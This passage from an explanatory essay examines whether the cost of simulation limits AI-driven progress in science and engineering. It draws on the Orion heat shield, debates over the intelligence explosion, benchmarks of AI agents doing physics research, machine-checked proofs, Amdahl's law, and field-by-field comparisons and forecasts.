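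According to NASA, investigators took about 200 samples from the shield and studied data from the sensors inside it to find out why it had cracked. Pressure had built up inside the material, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, and the more permeable parts had not lost char in the same way. The "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and descends again, was a large contributor. Ground tests before the flight had heated the material faster than the real re-entry did, and this faster heating let a porous char form and the gas escape.

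This supports Lee's main point. The failure depended on how easily gas could pass through particular blocks of material under conditions the ground tests had not reproduced. If NASA had trained an AI to choose re-entry paths in its 2022 simulator, the AI would probably have favoured the skip, because it sheds speed and makes the landing more precise. More training in the same simulator would not have helped, because nothing in it would have penalised the skip.

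But the failure involved known physics, since engineers already understood that trapped gas builds up pressure. A simulator that included this process and used measured permeabilities might have predicted the cracking. An AI that reviewed each assumption might also have recommended ground tests at lower heating rates, though somebody would still have had to run them.

King's view holds up better after the flight. NASA used the sensor data to validate its computer models, kept the heat shield design for Artemis II and changed the re-entry path. In April 2026 the capsule returned safely with four people on board. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that first inspections found minimal char loss, and NASA (2026) planned to use images taken from aircraft to work out when the char was lost. One flight's measurements, with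 the samples and new ground tests, were enough to correct the prediction for the next. But the new path avoided the worst conditions, so the success doesn't show that the models could predict the shield's behavior on another long skip.

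## Does simulation cost limit progress driven by AI?

The engineers who corrected the prediction for Orion's heat shield used computer models, ground tests and data from a flight. An advanced AI could do the modelling much faster, but it would still need the tests or the flight. Some critics of ambitious AI forecasts make a general argument along these lines. Written out in full, it has five premises:

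1. Progress in science and engineering requires accurate predictions of how new things will behave.
2. Accurate predictions require simulations that resolve all the detail that matters.
3. The cost of those simulations grows steeply with resolution or with the number of variables.
4. Greater intelligence cannot change how the cost grows.
5. Where simulation costs too much, people have to experiment, and experiments are slow.

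If all five hold, even a very intelligent AI would soon run out of things it could work out by calculation, and progress would then continue at the speed of experiments.

Simulation costs grow steeply for fine grids, turbulence and interacting electrons. But multigrid reduced the work of solving Poisson's equation from growing as n⁷ to growing as n³. Wall-modelled simulations can also predict an airliner's lift without resolving most of the eddies around it. The argument that simulation cost limits AI-driven progress therefore fails as a general rule, though it may still hold for a particular problem. Its best-known versions start from chemistry, materials and language models.

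### Naam's argument from chemistry

In early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design smarter and smarter AIs at an accelerating pace. Naam pointed out that computing power per dollar had risen by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Yet computers still could not solve the exact equation for more than a few electrons, and the work for even the fastest approximations grew with the square of the system's size. If designing a mind is similarly hard, each improvement should be smaller than the last.

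*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a calculation from Naam's original post. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. Naam concluded that this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

One way to get 70% is to measure the successor's improvement from the team's level instead of from the level of the AI the team built. If the team is at level 1 and the AI is at level 2, the AI can do twice as much work in the same time, enough for √2, or 1.41, times as much intelligence. Multiplying the team's level by 1.41 puts the successor at 1.41, about 70% of the AI's level. But the team had already built an AI at level 2, so the AI should do 1.41 times better than that and reach 2.83. As Gwern notes, the AI could match its own level just by copying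 itself.

Naam's updated post corrects the figure to a successor 40% more intelligent than its designer. The rule behind it is

successor = 2 × √designer

which gives levels of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. The gains shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%, and the levels approach 4, so the first AI's intelligence eventually doubles and then stops growing.

The levels stop at 4 because every generation gets the same time and computing power, an assumption Gwern also criticises. If each generation has twice the computing power of the last, the rule becomes 2 × √(designer × computing), and the levels are 2, 4, 8 and 16, doubling for as long as computing power does. The calculation therefore shows that a steep rise in design work can stop runaway growth on fixed hardware, but chemistry gives no reason to think that the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence.

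The computing time of some recent chemistry methods grows only slightly faster than the number of electrons. Predicting protein structures was one of Naam's examples of a problem that had stayed hard, and AlphaFold now does it.

Naam's other example, Intel, is stronger. The company uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop did not accelerate progress, since each doubling still took about as long as the last. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an estimate that semiconductor research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept up the pace by adding far more researchers and money. AI could supply the researchers, but a new chip factory would still take time and billions of dollars to build.

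William Hertling's reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several uncertain numbers. The same caution applies to the argument from simulation cost, which needs all five of its premises to hold. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding in some field, independently of the others, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five held.

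### Approximate answers and small advantages

Gwern's main objection is that theorems about steep computing requirements usually concern the worst case, an exact answer and a fully general method, and a practical agent can do without all three. For example, finding the shortest route through 20 cities means choosing among about 6 × 10^16 routes, and no known method solves every large case of this problem quickly. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

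An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if somebody puts markers on the floor. Aircraft designers similarly face an easier problem because an airliner spends most of its flight in conditions that simulations handle well even when they average over turbulence.

This reply is good when a slightly worse answer is almost as useful as the best one, as with a delivery route. It is weaker when a small error changes the outcome. For example, a small error in an energy barrier can change a predicted reaction rate several-fold, and a few degrees of tilt can determine whether a wing stalls.

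Gwern adds that a powerful AI could obtain more computing power. The benefit would depend on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. A million times more computing power allows a Reynolds number 100 times higher in a direct simulation of turbulence. If the computation doubles with each added electron, the same increase allows only 20 more electrons.

Small advantages can also compound. By Gwern's estimate, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. The comparison with research is imperfect, since a flow simulation's accuracy doesn't depend on how good a rival's is. But research has many stages, and if an AI did each of ten stages 10% better and the gains multiplied, the result would be about 2.6 times better.

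Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to derive limits on AI from computing costs has to work out how those costs affect performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects the outcome. This has to be done separately for each field.

### Band gaps and undiscovered approximations

The computational physicist who estimated the time for band-gap calculations also concluded that any AI has to approximate, because its computing power is finite, and will need experiments to find out which of its approximations are wrong. The physicist's main evidence is that no practical method can predict the band gap of any given material to within 1%.

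But the physicist also explains why inaccurate calculations are useful. Suppose a laboratory wants a material with certain properties and has 1,000 candidates, many of which nobody has ever made. A rough calculation rules out 900 of them, a better one rules out 90 of the remaining 100, and the best available method picks one of the last ten. If the three methods take 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation per material, the search takes 111,000 units. Using the best method on every candidate would take 10 million.

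A rough calculation used to screen materials only has to avoid ruling out the best candidates, so an error of 20% may do no harm. A laboratory then makes the chosen material and measures it. This kind of work can progress without accurate predictions, as long as somebody can make and test the result.

A superintelligent AI might find much better approximations, but whether they exist is a mathematical question, and nobody should be confident of the answer without evidence. No law of nature guarantees that every useful quantity can be calculated in practice.

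This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to anyone confident that better approximations don't exist. Some later results support the optimists, including the learned functional Skala and the estimate of the FeMo-cofactor model's energy on ordinary computers. But neither makes band gap predictions accurate to within 1%, and the hardness proofs make a fast, exact method for all molecules very unlikely. An AI could still find better approximations for the materials engineers care about.

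Better approximations also can't replace missing information. The physicist gives the example of an AI that must guess a password and knows it is the name of the owner's first cat. If a stranger named the cat, the AI couldn't work out the name even with perfect knowledge of the owner's family.

### Language models and small exponents

Coveney and Succi argue that AI systems improve too slowly with scale to be reliable enough for science. They start from a language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. The loss falls as a very small power of the resources used. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, a tenfold reduction takes 10^10 times the resources. For computing power the exponent is only 0.05, so the same reduction takes 10^20 times as much. Plain random sampling, which scientists already consider computationally demanding, takes 100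 times as much to reduce its error tenfold.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same calculation and applies it to past GPT models. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, each step should have cut the loss by only about 19%, yet each made the models obviously more capable. Forethought concludes that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures improve.

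Coveney and Succi themselves warn that training loss is not the same as error in a simulation. Many wrong predictions of the next word are harmless, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. Even a perfect model of English could not predict every next word, so a tenfold reduction in loss may be impossible, and a model can be useful without it.

The paper also covers only plain language models, not models trained to reason step by step or agents, which can use tools. An agent can write and run a program instead of guessing a number one word at a time. A second-order solver for a three-dimensional flow needs only 100 times the computation for a tenfold smaller error, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

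*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

One of the problems was to calculate the width of the first disturbances to develop in a fluid moving over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000. The expected method was a three-dimensional simulation. GPT-6 Astra found the right answer on a virtual machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 100 million grid points with five 64-bit numbers each.

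Coveney and Succi were wrong to be pessimistic about well-defined calculations like these. But Chandra and colleagues point out that before a calculation can begin, someone has to choose an interesting question, turn it into something calculable, and switch to a related question if the first proves too hard. In their experience, agents are still poor at these steps.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process. Agents had to produce a literature review, a plan, results and a finished paper for each of 56 projects that physicists had already completed. Each agent tried every project three times. The most successful, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). It got the numerical results right in 46% of all its attempts, so many of its failures came from other parts of the work.

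You et al. also examined GPT-6 Astra's attempts. Among the failures, 48% involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning and 34% involved poor judgement about what was important. Mistakes in physics were less common. Sometimes an agent checked its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the answer. Similarly, refining a simulation's grid won't reveal that its equations leave something out, because the answer will still converge.

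These failures have little to do with the cost of simulation, and newer models fail less often. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of its attempts at its highest setting, while GPT-6 Astra passed 23%.

### Reasoning instead of simulation

Sometimes a proof can show how a system behaves without a simulation. For example, the weighted-average argument for the copper bar proves that if F is at most one half, every temperature stays between 20 and 100 °C for any grid size, number of steps and starting profile within that range. A simulation covers only one of these cases at a time.

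The difference matters more in software. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them, while testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs for one library, which is for RISC-V chips, show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to take years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

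Proofs can also settle questions that no simulation can. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches an infinite speed in a finite time. A simulation can show a quantity becoming very large, but every grid eventually becomes too coarse to follow it. In 2014 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a fluid without viscosity in which the strongest rotation grew 300 million-fold. The result was strong evidence of a blow-up but not a proof.

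In September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that solutions of the viscous Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Chandra and colleagues list this problem among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with a great deal of help from AI, that needs no outside force.

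These results give little help to an engineer who needs the drag of a particular wing. The fluid proofs construct special flows that blow up but don't give the force on a given shape at a given speed. A software proof could guarantee that a flow program solves its equations correctly, but the computed drag would still be wrong if the program's turbulence model was wrong.

Mathematicians can prove limits on some quantities that engineers measure. In 1992, Charles Doering and Peter Constantin proved an upper limit on how much energy a turbulent fluid between two sliding plates can turn into heat. But even improved versions of that limit are well above the measured values. To find a wing's drag to within 1%, engineers still have to run a simulation or use a wind tunnel.

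### How much slow experiments hold back research

Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on the speedup from extra processors, also applies to research. The table shows how much faster a whole project becomes when AI speeds up only part of it.

| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
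| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 34 times | 50 times |

If experiments take 20% of a project's time and nobody can shorten them, the project can finish at most five times faster, however intelligent the AI is. Thorstad uses the same reasoning to argue against rapid self-improvement in AI. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

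The fixed share can shrink, though. Suppose a five-year project includes a year of experiments, run in ten rounds that each depend on the one before. If better planning reduces the ten rounds to four, the experiments take 0.4 years, and the maximum speed-up rises from 5 to 12.5. An AI might achieve this by choosing more informative experiments, or by using a rough simulation to rule out poor options in advance.

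Amdahl's law also limits only how soon one project can finish, and a laboratory can run many projects at once. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, seven of them for human trials and regulatory review. Even if AI did all the earlier work instantly, development would still take seven years, a speedup of only 1.7 times. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, each still taking seven years.

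Drugs that work better would also need smaller trials. Random error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of patients, so a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to show that the drug works. Trials that look for rare side effects or measure survival over many years would shrink less.

The history of drug development shows that cheaper computing doesn't by itself make research more productive. Thorstad cites a study that found that each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Tighter regulation explains part of the decline, but Thorstad attributes most of it to good ideas becoming harder to find. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because they too would make the easy discoveries first.

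### Five fields compared

Simulation cost is only one of several limits, and its importance differs from field to field.

| Field | What limits progress most | Available substitute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Data, because errors in the starting state grow | Networks trained on past weather | One such ensemble was up to 20% more accurate than the physics-based one on about 1,000 times less energy, but day-to-day forecasts still have a limit of about two weeks |
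| Aircraft | Resolution, especially near stall | Wall-modelled simulation and wind tunnels | Two seconds of direct simulation of an airliner would take about 160 years, while wall-modelled runs take about a day but are unreliable near maximum lift |
| Semiconductor materials | State-space dimension, then unmeasured impurities | Approximate electron calculations, followed by tests of the best candidates | No practical method reliably gets band gaps to within 1%, and one phosphorus atom per million can change silicon's conductivity by a factor of millions |
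| Drugs | Experiments on people | Predicted protein structures and better choice of candidates | AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes well, but trials still take years and most drugs fail in them |
| Fusion | State-space dimension, then experiments on full-size reactors | Five-dimensional plasma simulations and automatic control | Averaging over the particles' circling cuts the grid 100-fold, but ITER's 2024 schedule puts its first use of full fusion fuel in 2039 |

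Aircraft design is the strongest case for the claim that the compute needed for simulation limits progress. Engineers know the equations for airflow and can measure the shape of a wing, so a fully resolved simulation that took little compute would answer many of their questions. But they already design and certify safe aircraft without one, by combining simulations that need less compute with wind-tunnel and flight tests. Better simulation would reduce the number of tests and make unusual designs less risky.

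A perfect simulation of a drug molecule attaching to a protein would help chemists, but it would cover only a small part of what happens in a patient. The drug also comes into contact with thousands of other proteins, and patients differ in their genes, diets and other illnesses. Nobody has collected most of the data needed to simulate a whole person.

Engineers can sometimes control a fusion plasma even when they can't predict its behavior for long. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator to adjust the magnets of TCV, a Swiss fusion device. The network then held a real plasma in several shapes in the device. The simulator didn't have to resolve the turbulence, because the network received new measurements thousands of times per second and used them to correct the plasma's position.

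But being able to control a reactor doesn't establish how long its walls will last. Fast neutrons from the fuel gradually damage them, and existing test facilities cannot reproduce the conditions of a power plant. Simulations can estimate the damage, but engineers will still need to expose wall materials to those conditions for years to confirm the estimates.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree less about simulation than about how far AI can shorten experiments, run them in parallel or avoid them.

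In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, accepts much of the argument about limits. He writes that cells and animals develop at their own speed, that some problems lack data, and that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead. Yet he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, mainly by directing laboratory work and inventing better tools, as human biologists did with gene editing. He gives simulation a smaller role, as one possible way to predict how patients will respond to a drug.

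A single project can speed up tenfold only if the steps that can't be shortened take at most 10% of its current time. Today's drug trials take far more than that. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so better drugs would need less testing. His prediction therefore depends on AI finding drugs with much larger effects, and on many more projects running at once.

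In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human researchers ever has. This is most plausible for research that needs only thought and computing, since any laboratories needed would have to be built at a similar pace.

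Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Much depends on how long each round of AI self-improvement takes. If each round has to include a six-month experiment, for example, there can be no more than two rounds a year.

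The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI-driven change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that AI could master games by playing against itself because a computer can simulate a game exactly and with little computation. Important real-world tasks are harder to simulate, and mistakes in them can do serious harm, so developers have to proceed slowly, as they did with self-driving cars. Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument about training in simulators.

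Narayanan and Kapoor also warn in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that better predictions can delay better theories. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could improve their model's forecasts by adding more circles, without discovering that the model was wrong. A neural network fitted to measurements could have the same effect if scientists stopped asking why it works.

Their slow timetable fits drugs and reactors better than mathematics and software. A computer can check a proof or run a program without anyone building anything physical, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again within minutes. This helps explain why AI produced so many results in mathematics and software in 2026. It also makes those results weak evidence for equally fast progress in fields where each attempt takes months or years.
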